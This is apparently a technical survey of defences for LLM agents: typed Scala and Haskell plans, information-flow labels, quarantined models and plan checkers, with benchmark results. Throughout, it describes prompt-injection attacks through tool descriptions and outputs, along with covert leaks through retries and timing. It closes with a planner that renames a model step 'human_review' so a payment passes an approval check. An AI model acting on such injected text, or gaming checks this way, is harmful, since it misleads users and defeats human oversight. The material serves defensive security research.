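The differences are small, and most favour TACIT. But the airline and retail tools return ordinary data, and their published types list no permission objects, so those results show how writing typed Scala affects performance, not how a strict policy does. The result may not generalise to other typed systems. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also has models write Scala, reports 76% on τ²-Bench, compared with 90% for ordinary tool calls with the same model.

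TACIT's AgentDojo results do include classified data. With two older models, TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of tasks, depending on the suite. One of 1,926 attacks counted as successful, because the agent quoted hotel reviews that the policy allowed it to show. Odersky and colleagues did not run the same agent without the wrapper, so the policy's effect on task completion is unknown.

### The cost of typed tool libraries

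Somebody has to write a typed function for every tool and decide which results are secret and which actions need permission. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and whoever writes it needs to understand capture checking. The airline and retail tools took a few hundred lines each, about as much as the JSON schemas they replaced. Odersky and colleagues suggest that models could draft these parts for people to review. The decisions about secrets and permissions matter more than the amount of code, because the wrapper doesn't protect a secret that a tool returns as plain text.

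TACIT is easier to add to an existing agent than ELBA, since the agent can be written in any language and sends only its programs to TACIT. The guarantee covers only those programs. An agent that also has an ordinary command-line tool can use it to read the secret folder without going through TACIT. The guarantee also doesn't cover external programs that a typed program starts, because the Scala compiler can't check them. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox around the whole agent.

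The technology is also young. Scala's documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable". According to VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction*, safe mode was available only in the compiler's nightly (test) builds in spring 2026. ELBA has an advantage here because Safe Haskell and LIO are more than a decade old.

### What the types leave unproved

A program of the right type can still do the wrong thing, such as pay last month's invoice, summarise the wrong contract or choose the worst of fifty papers. More detailed types could rule out some of these mistakes. Zhou and colleagues mention types that could limit resources or allow an authorisation to be used only once. A type could also, in principle, state the budget in variant (d). The checker would then need proofs like those for loop invariants, and the model would have more to write.

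Types also don't prevent harm through permitted actions. An agent that may email the user's colleagues can send them false information. When Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks on LACUNA, eight of 1,898 succeeded, although each agent had only the permissions its task required. They note that their types can't stop an attacker from misusing a permission the task needs. TACIT's types don't cover timing either. A pure function could take longer when a secret number is high, and an observer could learn about the number from the delay.

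Neither ELBA nor TACIT proves that a program ends. A function that calls itself forever can have the same type as one that finishes, so the executor needs a time limit. If a program can call the model again for more code, the executor also needs to limit how deeply those calls nest. A limit that is too low will stop a long but legitimate task.

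## Late-bound data: acting on values the plan has not seen

A program can pay an invoice whose amount nobody knew when the model wrote the program. The program refers to the amount by name, and the executor supplies the number later. Such *late-bound data* is the mildest kind of gap in a plan. The model may also not know how many invoices there will be, which tool will make the payment, or what steps the job will take, and each kind of gap weakens a different check.

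| Unknown when planning | Example | Check it weakens | What a checker can still establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | The amount on an invoice | Facts about particular values, such as "pays at most $500" | Types, order of calls, and where the value came from |
| The number of items | How many invoices are unpaid | Limits on time, cost and total spending | Order and information flow |
| The tool | Which payment app the user has installed | Permitted tools, and flow rules that depend on the tool | The order of the steps |
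| The steps | What a supplier's email asks the user to do | Order of actions, and steps that must happen | Limits on what any step may do |

A plan can use conditions to handle many unknown values and loops to handle an unknown number of items. Unknown steps are harder to handle, because most static checks work by examining the steps.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which presents an agent called FIDES, gives a formal test for whether a task's steps depend on its data. Let solutions(t, d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the stored data is d. The task is *data-independent* if

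⋂ solutions(t, d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. By the paper's classification, 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-independent, though 51 of these need a model to summarise or extract something along the way. The other 20 are data-dependent, but some of them may still suit a plan written in advance, because the definition considers only single sequences. For example, variant (b), which pays an invoice only if it is under $500, counts as data-dependent, yet a plan with one condition handles it.

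### Passing values by name

FIDES chooses one call at a time, like an ordinary agent, but hides untrusted data from the model that does the choosing. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation so far. It shows the model the fields that are at least as trusted, and stores the others in memory under names. If the user asks it to send her top three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model makes two calls:

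1. Read three emails. The text comes back as a name, `#read_emails_0`.
2. Send a message to the colleague, with `#read_emails_0` as its content.

Ordinary code replaces the name with the text just before the second call. An instruction hidden in an email can't redirect the message, because the model that picked the recipient never read the email. The attacker can still affect the message's content, though, as with a plan fixed in advance.

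In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an old model, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against an agent that could only pass data by name. But average task completion across the four suites fell from 84% to 47%. The restricted agent couldn't summarise an email because it couldn't read it, and GPT-4o sometimes confused one name with another.

### Extracting values with a model that has no tools

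To read hidden data, FIDES can send it to a quarantined model, as SPA does. The planner gives this model a question and declares the form of the answer, such as yes or no, one of five categories, or a record with a date and a list of names. While generating the answer, the software blocks any token that would break this form. *ETAS* (2026) describes a programming language for agents in which each agent step declares a limit on the effects that can escape the step, as well as a structured output type. A checker can then determine the form of the result and what the step might have done to produce it.

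A value can match its declared form and still be false. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues) gives an example with two apps that quote fares. The malicious one, QuickRide, returned an instruction to report that its rival charged $85. The system expected a price, so the instruction caused a type error and the rival's real fare of $51.40 reached the user. If QuickRide had returned a false price for itself, the system would have accepted it. Likewise, a check on form alone would accept an attacker's account number in place of a supplier's.

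A narrow form limits how much an attacker can convey. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits, while free text has no such limit. FIDES can therefore record an answer's type in its label, which lets a deployer allow untrusted yes-or-no answers, but not untrusted text, to influence an action. Suppose a user asks the agent to check her email for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The planner has the quarantined model check for a request and reads only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is "yes", the planner has the quarantined model extract the details as a record, then passes the record to the calendar tool by name.

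This exception is risky when the attacker needs only one bit, such as whether to approve a refund. Repeated questions also give the attacker more bits. FIDES's evaluation left the feature out, so there are no results for how well it works. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that nobody looking at a run can tell whether a value let through this way was an intended exception or a real leak. They prefer an explicit endorsement in the program. In their example, a model sorts an untrusted email into a category, and the program maps the answer to one of a short list of known tags and only then marks the tag as trusted.

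### Assuming a property and testing it later

A checker can also reason about a value it has never seen by assuming something about it. Take variant (d), which pays invoices within a $2,000 budget, and suppose a tool or model selects the invoices. The tool promises a property P, that the amounts add up to at most $2,000. The work then splits in two:

- Before execution, the checker proves that P(x) implies the rule for every possible selection x.
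- When the actual selection v arrives, the executor tests P(v) before using it.

Soteria treats the postconditions of its tools this way. If the test passes, the proof applies to the actual value, so the rule is as secure as if the checker had known the value in advance. If the test fails, the agent must stop. Zhao and colleagues suggest building such conditions into types, so that a program could require a whole number within a certain range, but they have not implemented this.

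The method works only for properties the executor can compute. The executor can add up amounts, but it can't determine from the digits of an account number whether the account belongs to Acme, so for variant (e) it needs an independent record, such as the user's payee list.

### Choosing the tool later

Li and colleagues postpone the choice of tools until after the plan is written, to protect the planner from tool descriptions, which an attacker may have written. In one of their attacks on an earlier system, the description of a tool called QuickRide included an instruction to leave its rival out of the plan, and the planner followed it.

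In ACE, the planner sees the user's request and, if necessary, a trusted summary of what the agent's environment offers. It sees no installed tools. It invents *abstract apps*, each with a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs, and writes a plan that calls them:

```
doc = DocumentLoader(filename="file.txt")
res = TextSummarizer(text=doc)
display(res)
```

The plan language is a restricted form of Python with conditions and loops. A second stage matches each abstract app to an installed one. It discards installed apps whose descriptions differ too much from the abstract app's. A model then judges whether each remaining app can do the job and translates between the abstract app's inputs and outputs and those of the installed app. The model judges each pair separately, so an app's description can help that app get accepted but can't cause a competing app to be rejected.

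The order of steps is fixed before the matching, but the information-flow check has to wait for it. Each installed app f has a clearance, such as "personal" or "financial". A call that sends the values x₁ to xₙ to f must satisfy

label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ) ⊑ clearance(f)

where ⊑ means "may flow to". The result takes the label clearance(f), because the app might return anything it is cleared to know. A plan that loads bank details and emails them fails if the email app has only "personal" clearance, but could pass with an email app cleared for financial data. ACE checks the proposed matchings and stops with an error if none is secure. It treats branches as SPA does, but its loops can carry variables from one pass to the next, so it has to repeat the analysis as Hunt and Sands do.

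Li and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee this check is sound, because Python's behaviour at runtime is so complex. They suggest that a small, formally defined language would allow a proof.

ACE resisted every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's output contains malicious instructions. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, it used an attacker's tool three times. It chose the tool because its description, such as analysing market data, suited the task, not because of the injected text. Li and colleagues don't count these cases as security violations, which is fair for a test of prompt injection. But the cases show that a checker that doesn't know which tool will be used can't rule out one whose description suits the task but is false.

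On three sets of tool-use tasks, ACE reached the right final result in 80% to 100% of cases with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The tasks suited this design because their tools did simple things, such as typing a letter or looking up a record, and the trusted summary came from the benchmark's description of each task. On AgentDojo, failed matches were the main obstacle for SPA when it hid its real tools from the planner. Matching also gets expensive as tools accumulate, because each abstract app is paired with every installed one. With GPT-4.1, a request cost about $0.01 for one tool and $0.27 for 26.

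### Plans that write further plans

If the steps themselves are unknown, a plan can include a request for another plan. ELBA, the Haskell system of Zhou and colleagues, allows a generated program to call `agent` again. Their bibliography agent might look at one search result before deciding what to do. In simplified form:

```
hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
if null hits then return ()
else do
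  bib <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
  agent library ("First result: " ++ show bib)
```

The whole program must have the type `BibIO ()`, so the compiler infers that the program written in response to the last line must have it too. The outer program can give the inner one a stricter type, such as one that allows no effects, but not a looser one. Type checking therefore guarantees, before anything runs, that every later program, however deeply nested, will write only entries that came from the DBLP database. It doesn't determine how many entries there will be, in what order, or whether the process will end. An attacker who hid an instruction in a database entry might get the inner model to add irrelevant papers, but not invented ones.

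LACUNA, the Scala system of Zhao and colleagues, treats every request to the model as a hole in a program. The call `agent[T](task)` marks a place where the program needs a value of type T. When execution gets there:

1. The model receives the task, the type T, the surrounding code, and the names and types of the available variables.
2. It returns Scala code to fill the hole, which may contain further holes.
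3. The compiler inserts the code at that point and checks the result under the same rules as the rest of the program.
4. If the code passes, it runs. Otherwise the model gets the error messages and tries again.

The system accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code does the subtraction but returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100, whereas Python would have done the subtraction before the error appeared. This protection covers only one hole at a time, so if an accepted piece of code makes a payment and then reaches a hole that the model can't fill, the payment has already happened.

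Holes also let a plan adapt to confidential data. For example, a hosted model that writes a program to review a contract can leave a hole in the program. A model on the user's own computer then reads the contract and fills the hole with code to process it. The compiler checks that this code has no access to files, the network or the hosted model.

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions about a fixed collection of documents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code, and the model needed 0.7 retries per question on average. The model answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, but the test included no ordinary agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the typed holes helped or hurt.

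τ²-Bench did include a comparison. Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA as on par with ordinary tool calls, but its overall score was 14 points lower, which looks like a substantial loss, and on the retail tasks the gap was 22 points. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the retail code, and each task needed about seven retries. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 3% of its code rejected on retail tasks but 89% on telecom tasks. Rejected code does no harm, but an agent that can't get its code accepted doesn't help the customer either.

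In ELBA and LACUNA, the types and rules exist before the model starts work. Pact, a small typed language for agent workflows, also lets tool calls and models produce types and rules while the program runs. A call can return a type that later data must match, a workflow to run as a subroutine, or a policy that restricts later operations. Pact checks each one against the surrounding program when it appears. This would suit an agent that learns the layout of a database only after connecting to it. Pact's developers report that its method of repairing failures reduced the model's output by almost two-thirds and halved the running time, compared with programs that rely on assertions. Because a policy can only restrict the agent, a forged one from an untrusted source can at worst block useful work, and cannot grant a permission that would allow a theft.

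### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues prove a result about agents that write code after reading data and whose code is not checked in advance. Their language, LLMbda, has operations that send a prompt to a model, run its reply as code, branch off a temporary conversation, and clear a conversation. Every value and every conversation has a label, and code written by a model gets the label of the conversation it came from. If the model has read an untrusted email in that conversation, its code runs as untrusted and cannot use a payment tool that requires trust.

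The theorem is a form of *noninterference*, which means that some inputs have no influence on some outputs. Take two starting states that differ only in data an observer may not see. Models reply at random, so each state leads to a range of visible outcomes with probabilities μ₀ and μ₁. These may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish or a policy may stop it. The theorem states that there is a single set of values ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every visible outcome

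μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω

If both runs always finish, μ₀ and μ₁ must be equal, so the observer learns nothing at all. Otherwise, with u₀ and u₁ as the probabilities of not finishing, the difference has a limit:

½ Σ |μ₀ − μ₁| ≤ (u₀ + u₁) / 2

For example, if one run fails to finish 10% of the time and the other 20%, the outcomes can differ by at most 15 percentage points. The same theorem also applies when the two states differ only in text that an attacker controls, so the trusted results can differ only within this limit.

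This holds for every LLMbda program, including those that write and run further programs, whatever an attacker induces the model to write. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and the same code base contains the interpreter that runs the agents. So nobody has to check each plan for information flow. But enforcement happens at runtime, so a program can still stop halfway. The theorem also doesn't cover the order of actions or whether the agent does its job.

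It also allows each run to reveal something by whether it finishes. Garby and colleagues show how this could expose a whole secret in CaMeL, whose retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker could repeat the attempt to obtain the rest. Endorsement is a further exception, made deliberately. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't leak secrets, but the theorem doesn't protect an agent that endorses a forged invoice.

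To test LLMbda, Garby and colleagues built an agent that writes a plan, repairs it against an artificial copy of the world, and only then runs it on real data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs in AgentDojo, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison somewhat favours the new agent, because that agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data in advance. LLMbda lets a model plan again after reading real data, but this agent settles its plan beforehand.

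### Planning once or repeatedly

Designers disagree about whether an agent should change its plan after reading outside data. SPA, CaMeL and ACE fix the plan's text before the agent reads any. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed program is much easier to reason about than one that changes in response to data. If the plan is fixed, whatever a checker proves about the order of steps holds for every run, and a person can read the whole plan beforehand. Planning once also takes less compute than writing a new plan at every turn, as Soteria does.

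A fixed plan also protects steps that should happen. In another of Li and colleagues' attacks, QuickRide returned a warning that all fare-calculating tools were being used to distribute drugs. The older system, which decided each step after reading the previous result, gave up without calling the legitimate app. That system had no labels, but labels might not have helped, because they can block a forbidden call but can't make an agent carry out a call that an attacker has persuaded it to skip.

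FIDES and ELBA alternate between reading and acting. Zhou and colleagues argue that making a model write all its code before it reads any data limits what it can do. They say types and labels can provide the security instead. FIDES lets its planner *inspect* a hidden value when it has to. The conversation then takes on the value's label, and the policy blocks later actions that require trust. With policies on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same policies, and no attack violated the policies. With o1, a stronger model, the gap grew to 16 points.

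*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* adds that most evaluations make secure agents look worse than they are. They count a blocked action as a failure, but compare the result with an undefended agent that may do anything. In practice, many agents ask the user before doing anything consequential. A fairer measure is how much an agent can do without asking. The paper presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that knows the policies and has to justify inspecting anything. These were the completion rates with o3-mini when no agent could ask for approval:

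| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels, asking only when a policy fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia needed 19 approvals to complete 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 37 to complete 75.7%. These counts are based on the assumption that people approve the right requests, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People might be more careful if they received fewer requests.

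These figures are good evidence for labels and for telling the planner the rules. They are weaker evidence for repeated planning, because none of the agents compared fixed its plan in advance, and a fixed plan could also include requests for approval. A CaMeL plan can contain conditions, so tool results can determine which branch runs. The paper's statement that CaMeL's plans can't depend on tool results is therefore true only of the plans' text.

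Other comparisons are inconclusive. ELBA's lead over CaMeL on the Slack tasks may partly reflect their different policies. Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA's AgentDojo results with published figures for CaMeL. LACUNA completed more tasks in three of the four suites with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but CaMeL did so with o4-mini. A convincing test would run both approaches with the same model, tools and policy, and let both ask the user the same questions.

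### Variant (e) under both approaches

Variant (e) is to pay an invoice into the account printed on it. An agent that plans once might write:

```
inv  = read_invoice("A-1042")
acct = ask_model(inv, "account number", form: IBAN)
pay(acct, inv.total)
```

If payments require trusted inputs, a static check rejects this plan. The planner can add an endorsement of *acct* and *inv.total*, but the plan will then pay whatever account the invoice names. The plan's fixed text still guarantees that the agent makes only one payment and does nothing else.

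FIDES would make the same three calls one at a time, seeing only names for the invoice and the account number. The task is data-independent, because these calls work for any invoice, so planning again after each call gains nothing. Whether the payment goes through depends on the policy. In its AgentDojo tests, FIDES checked only whether trusted information had led to a tool call, not whether the call's arguments were trusted. Such a policy would allow the payment even to a forged account. AgentDojo seldom plants false values, so its results wouldn't reveal this weakness.

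Under a stricter policy, Prudentia would have to ask the user either to approve the payment or to endorse the invoice. Either takes one question, but approval is safer because the user sees the account number and the amount, and permits only that payment. If she endorses the invoice, the planner reads all of it as trusted text, including any hidden instructions, and can then make other payments.

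The approaches differ more when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email. A fixed plan needs a branch for every kind of job the planner can foresee. Prudentia can read the list and then work out the steps. If the list has ten jobs that each require trust, Prudentia can ask for ten approvals, or ask the user once to endorse the email. FIDES can't ask for endorsement, and it failed many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as a result. In those tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, but once it had read the file, the policy blocked the payments.

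Whichever approach an agent uses, somebody has to decide to trust an outsider's instructions before it acts on them. Whoever writes an endorsement into a fixed plan makes that decision before anyone has seen the instructions. An agent that reads the instructions first can show them to the user and ask about a particular payment.

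## How well models write plans in each language

A language may allow a plan that a model can't reliably write. Python can express variant (d), which pays invoices until a $2,000 budget runs out, but a model may still fail to update the running total. Comparing notations on the same tasks helps separate the limits of a language from the model's errors in writing it. Any notation can express a single tool call, so differences in performance on single calls show how well models write each notation. Differences on tasks with many dependent calls also reflect what each notation can express.

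### Text, JSON and Python in 2024

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of test on 17 models. The tests compared actions written as Python code with actions written in JSON and in a fixed text format. The Python actions used a system called CodeAct, which runs the code the model writes for each action and returns the output or error message.

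On single tool calls, Python was the best format for eight models, JSON for five and text for four. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, Python was best or tied for best for 12 models. The late-2023 version of GPT-4 made 82.7% of single calls correctly in JSON and 76.7% in Python. But with Python, it solved 74.4% of the multi-tool tasks, compared with 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and took about two fewer turns. Python worked better on these tasks because one piece of code can loop over a list and pass results from one tool to another.

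Weak models didn't benefit from Python in the same way. The best open-weight model solved 13.4% of the longer tasks in Python and 15.9% in JSON. All these models are now obsolete, so later comparisons better show how well current models write in each language.

### Fourteen models on BFCL v4

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary JSON calls with a single Python script that called the same functions. It used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard test of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. A task counted as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments, and a script that crashed scored zero.

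| Model | JSON calls | Python script | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | +6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | +1.6 |
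| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | +4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | +10.6 |

Python scripts did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but their average over all 14 was slightly lower, 77.0% against 78.6%. Each score has a margin of error of four or five points, so most of the small gains could be chance. The gains of GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra are too large to attribute to chance, but they are due in large part to weak JSON scores. Both models did worse in JSON than GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and their Python scores are only slightly above GPT-4o's JSON score.

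GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini had the three large losses because they often wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, although the prompt had warned against this. Scripts of more than one line then failed with a syntax error. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to model generation, but GPT-5-nano is older and smaller than GPT-5.4-mini and didn't make the mistake. The models had to put their Python inside a shell command within a tool call, so they may have had more trouble with quoting than with programming. They also had only one attempt, and seeing the error message might have been enough for them to fix the mistake.

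The same mistake helps explain why scripts scored lower on parallel tasks, which need several independent calls. Scripts averaged 71.4% on the curated parallel tasks and JSON 85.5%, though the gap narrows without the three failing models. In a separate test with 7 to 48 independent calls per task, 13 of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON. Claude Sonnet 5 was reliable in JSON up to 70 calls, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. Its scripts still made all 100 calls, because a loop stays the same length however many times it runs. GPT-5.6-Sol also managed 100 calls in JSON, so the format itself doesn't cause the limit.

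When each call depended on the one before, six models did better with scripts and seven did worse. However, the functions in these tasks just return the arguments they receive. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then for the perimeter of a square whose side has that length. The circumference function returns only the radius, so the script has to calculate 2π × 7 itself before it calls the second function. The comparison therefore tests whether models write calls correctly, but it doesn't test late-bound data, such as the amount on an invoice, which a model can't calculate without reading the invoice.

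### Scripts that use real results

A script that uses late-bound data has to refer to the right part of a result that the model hasn't seen. If the script reads an invoice's total as `inv["total"]` but the field is named `amount_due`, it crashes. A model that makes one call at a time can find the amount in the invoice, whatever the field is named.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) measured how much it matters whether tool definitions describe the fields that each tool returns. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks using 42 simulated tools that return data, with up to three script runs per task. One version of the tool definitions described the returned fields, while the other specified only whether the result was a record or a list.

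| Model | JSON calls | Scripts, fields described | Scripts, fields not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with scripts than with JSON calls when the descriptions were left out, but at least as well when they were included. A comparison that leaves out return types may therefore measure the effect of the documentation more than that of the language. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and tuned them on practice tasks, and the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. A typed library such as ELBA's already declares what each function returns because the checker needs this information, and those declarations probably help the model too.

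*I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer jobs, such as finding recurring payments in a transaction history. Its 240 tasks often need dozens of tool calls, which favours code. GPT-5.4 completed 18.6% of the tasks with JSON calls, 71.5% with scripts that each started afresh, and 80.0% in a notebook, where the model writes code in pieces and can reuse variables from earlier pieces. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.8%, 84.2% and 82.9% respectively.

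The notebook encourages a model to look at data before writing the next step, but it didn't help Claude. This is a mildly good sign for planning in advance. However, Claude could also run several scripts and read the output of each, so the test doesn't show how well it would do with one fixed plan. Writing more code before seeing any data can be wasteful. Running GPT-5.4 mini's scripts took 39% of the total time, because the model committed early to brute-force methods in a few of them, while running its notebook code took 0.2%.

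Whether a model does better with code than with JSON calls also depends on its size. In the Qwen3.5 family, models with at least 4 billion parameters did better with code, while those with 0.8 and 2 billion did slightly worse.

The choice of notation seems to affect cost more than success for agents that already work mainly with code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed the normal tools of Claude Code and Codex and left them one tool for running code. Pass rates changed by less than three percentage points. Costs fell by 25% for Claude on computation tasks and by 20% for Codex on changes to existing software. Claude's costs rose by 14% on software changes, though that increase could be chance.

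Companies that sell these tools report bigger benefits. In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answers 61.6% of a set of hard search questions when it can write code to filter the results, and 45.3% when it can't. The filter helps by keeping irrelevant text away from the model, which has little to do with writing plans. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example in which code reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but it doesn't measure accuracy. It also warns that running generated code requires a secure sandbox. Rai notes that *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) also found that code execution saves tokens and time but enlarges the attack surface.

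### What an unfamiliar notation costs

In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai attribute the advantage of code to training data, which they say contains code from millions of real projects but only a small, artificial set of tool calls. They give no figures, but if they are right, a newly invented plan language starts at a greater disadvantage than tool calls, because the model has never seen it.

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) replaces JSON with TOON and TRON, two recent formats designed to hold the same data in fewer tokens. Both can represent what JSON can, so the replacement tests fluency without changing expressiveness. Five configurations of medium-sized open-weight models attempted tasks from four benchmarks, using prompts that explained each format and included an example.

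When the models read tool descriptions and results in the new formats but still wrote their calls in JSON, average accuracy changed by between −14 and +3 points. The models had more trouble writing the new formats. Every configuration lost at least four points when it had to write TOON, and accuracy on BFCL's parallel tasks fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and format. In pilot runs, models also tended to go back to JSON when the prompt asked for TOON inside a labelled text field.

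These errors could cancel out the token savings the formats were meant to bring. In tasks with several turns, a call that the software couldn't parse led to another round of reasoning, so Qwen3-32B used up to 11% more tokens than with JSON. Even without errors, the prompt has to teach the model the format. Kutschka and Geiger cite a study by Matveev in which these instructions could use up all the tokens TOON saved on short outputs.

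TOON and TRON have no conditions or loops, and larger models may learn new formats more easily, so these results are only a rough guide to plan languages. Still, the results suggest that designers should restrict a familiar language where possible instead of inventing a new one. SPA's plans are JSON, and ACE's are a subset of Python. TACIT's agents, which write ordinary Scala under strict rules, did about as well on customer-service tasks as agents that made tool calls. A model writing in a subset of Python may use a feature that the subset leaves out, but the checker can easily detect this, and the model can usually write the same thing another way.

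### Blocking errors as the model writes

A model writes a plan one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, a program works out the set A of tokens that could continue a well-formed plan. It removes all the others and rescales the probabilities of those that remain:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), where v is in A and the sum covers every u in A

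FIDES uses constrained decoding to keep a quarantined model's answers in the declared form. In plans, constrained decoding can prevent missing brackets, misspelled keywords and absent fields. But an ordinary grammar can't express the rule that a variable must be defined before it is used, so a plan can still refer to a variable that doesn't exist.

The method can also hide the limits of a language. Suppose a plan language allows comparisons but no arithmetic, and the model is writing the budget test for variant (d). After the word `spent`, it gives a probability of 90% to "+", which would add the next invoice, and 6% to "greater than". The grammar forbids "+", so "greater than" becomes the most likely choice. The finished plan tests whether `spent` alone exceeds $2,000, so it detects overspending only after it has happened. Without the constraint, the model would have written the "+", and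 the checker would have rejected the plan. A rejection is more useful because it shows that the language can't express the task.

*Type-constrained decoding* extends the idea to types. It blocks a token if no completion of the program after that token could pass the type checker. For example, after `appendToBibFile` in ELBA's bibliography library, the model could write only expressions that can produce a `Trusted Bib`. This prevents more mistakes than a grammar does, but it is harder to implement because the checker has to analyze unfinished expressions.

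Better decoding could help more with a model that often makes type errors. ELBA's models rarely needed a retry on AgentDojo, so it would help them little. It might help Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more, because most of its Scala code was rejected on LACUNA's telecom tasks.

### Sending the errors back

Most of the systems described so far check a plan only after the model has finished it. If the plan fails, a *repair loop* returns the errors to the proposer for another attempt. A good error message identifies the step and the broken rule, and may include a case where the plan goes wrong. For the plan with the faulty budget test, the message might describe two invoices of $1,500 that the plan would pay in full.

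If each attempt had the same independent chance q of passing, the chance of passing within k attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

In practice, repeated attempts at a plan aren't independent. Without its library of sub-plans, Soteria accepted 23.3% of plans on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have accepted 91% within nine attempts, but it accepted 63% because plans kept breaking the same rules.

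Preventing errors doesn't always mean more tasks succeed. Mao and colleagues had a model turn past errors into short notes for later tasks. When it updated the notes after every task, tool errors fell from 181 to 82, but the pass rate stayed at about 81%. The agents had probably been recovering from most of these errors anyway.

Unlimited attempts can make results worse. In one of Rai's tests with 2,000 tools, an agent that lacked a tool it needed could keep requesting more tools. It completed 4 of 10 tasks and took almost four minutes on average. With a different procedure that allowed only two such requests, it completed 9 and took 16 seconds.

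Retrying is riskier after a crash than after a failed static check, because the code may already have taken some actions. Mao and colleagues' notebook runs code one statement at a time and, if a statement fails, keeps the results of the earlier ones. This saves work if those earlier statements only read data, but if one of them paid an invoice, a model that reruns all the code will pay it twice.

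### Can a model search for a plan that merely passes?

SPA gives the proposer no second attempt, so that nobody can keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. How serious this risk is depends on how often bad plans pass and on whether the request has a good plan at all. Let g be the chance that an attempt produces a good plan that passes, and b the chance that it produces a bad plan that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of accepting a bad plan within k attempts is

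b × (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = 1 − g − b

For an ordinary request with g = 50% and b = 1%, a system that gets one attempt accepts a good plan 50% of the time and a bad plan 1% of the time. With unlimited attempts, these chances rise to about 98% and 2%. The share of accepted plans that are bad stays the same, so for most purposes the retries are worth having.

Some requests, such as one to pay a forged invoice, have no acceptable plan. For these, g is zero, so every accepted plan is bad. If b is still 1%, the chance of accepting a bad plan rises from 1% with one attempt to 8.6% with nine.

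Error messages can make the problem worse than these figures show, because they direct the proposer to whatever the checker measures. Agentproof recognises some approval steps by name, so a proposer that learns its plan lacks an approval might rename a model step `human_review`. The new plan would pass without any person seeing the payment. The model needn't intend to deceive anyone, since the new name is a direct response to the error message.

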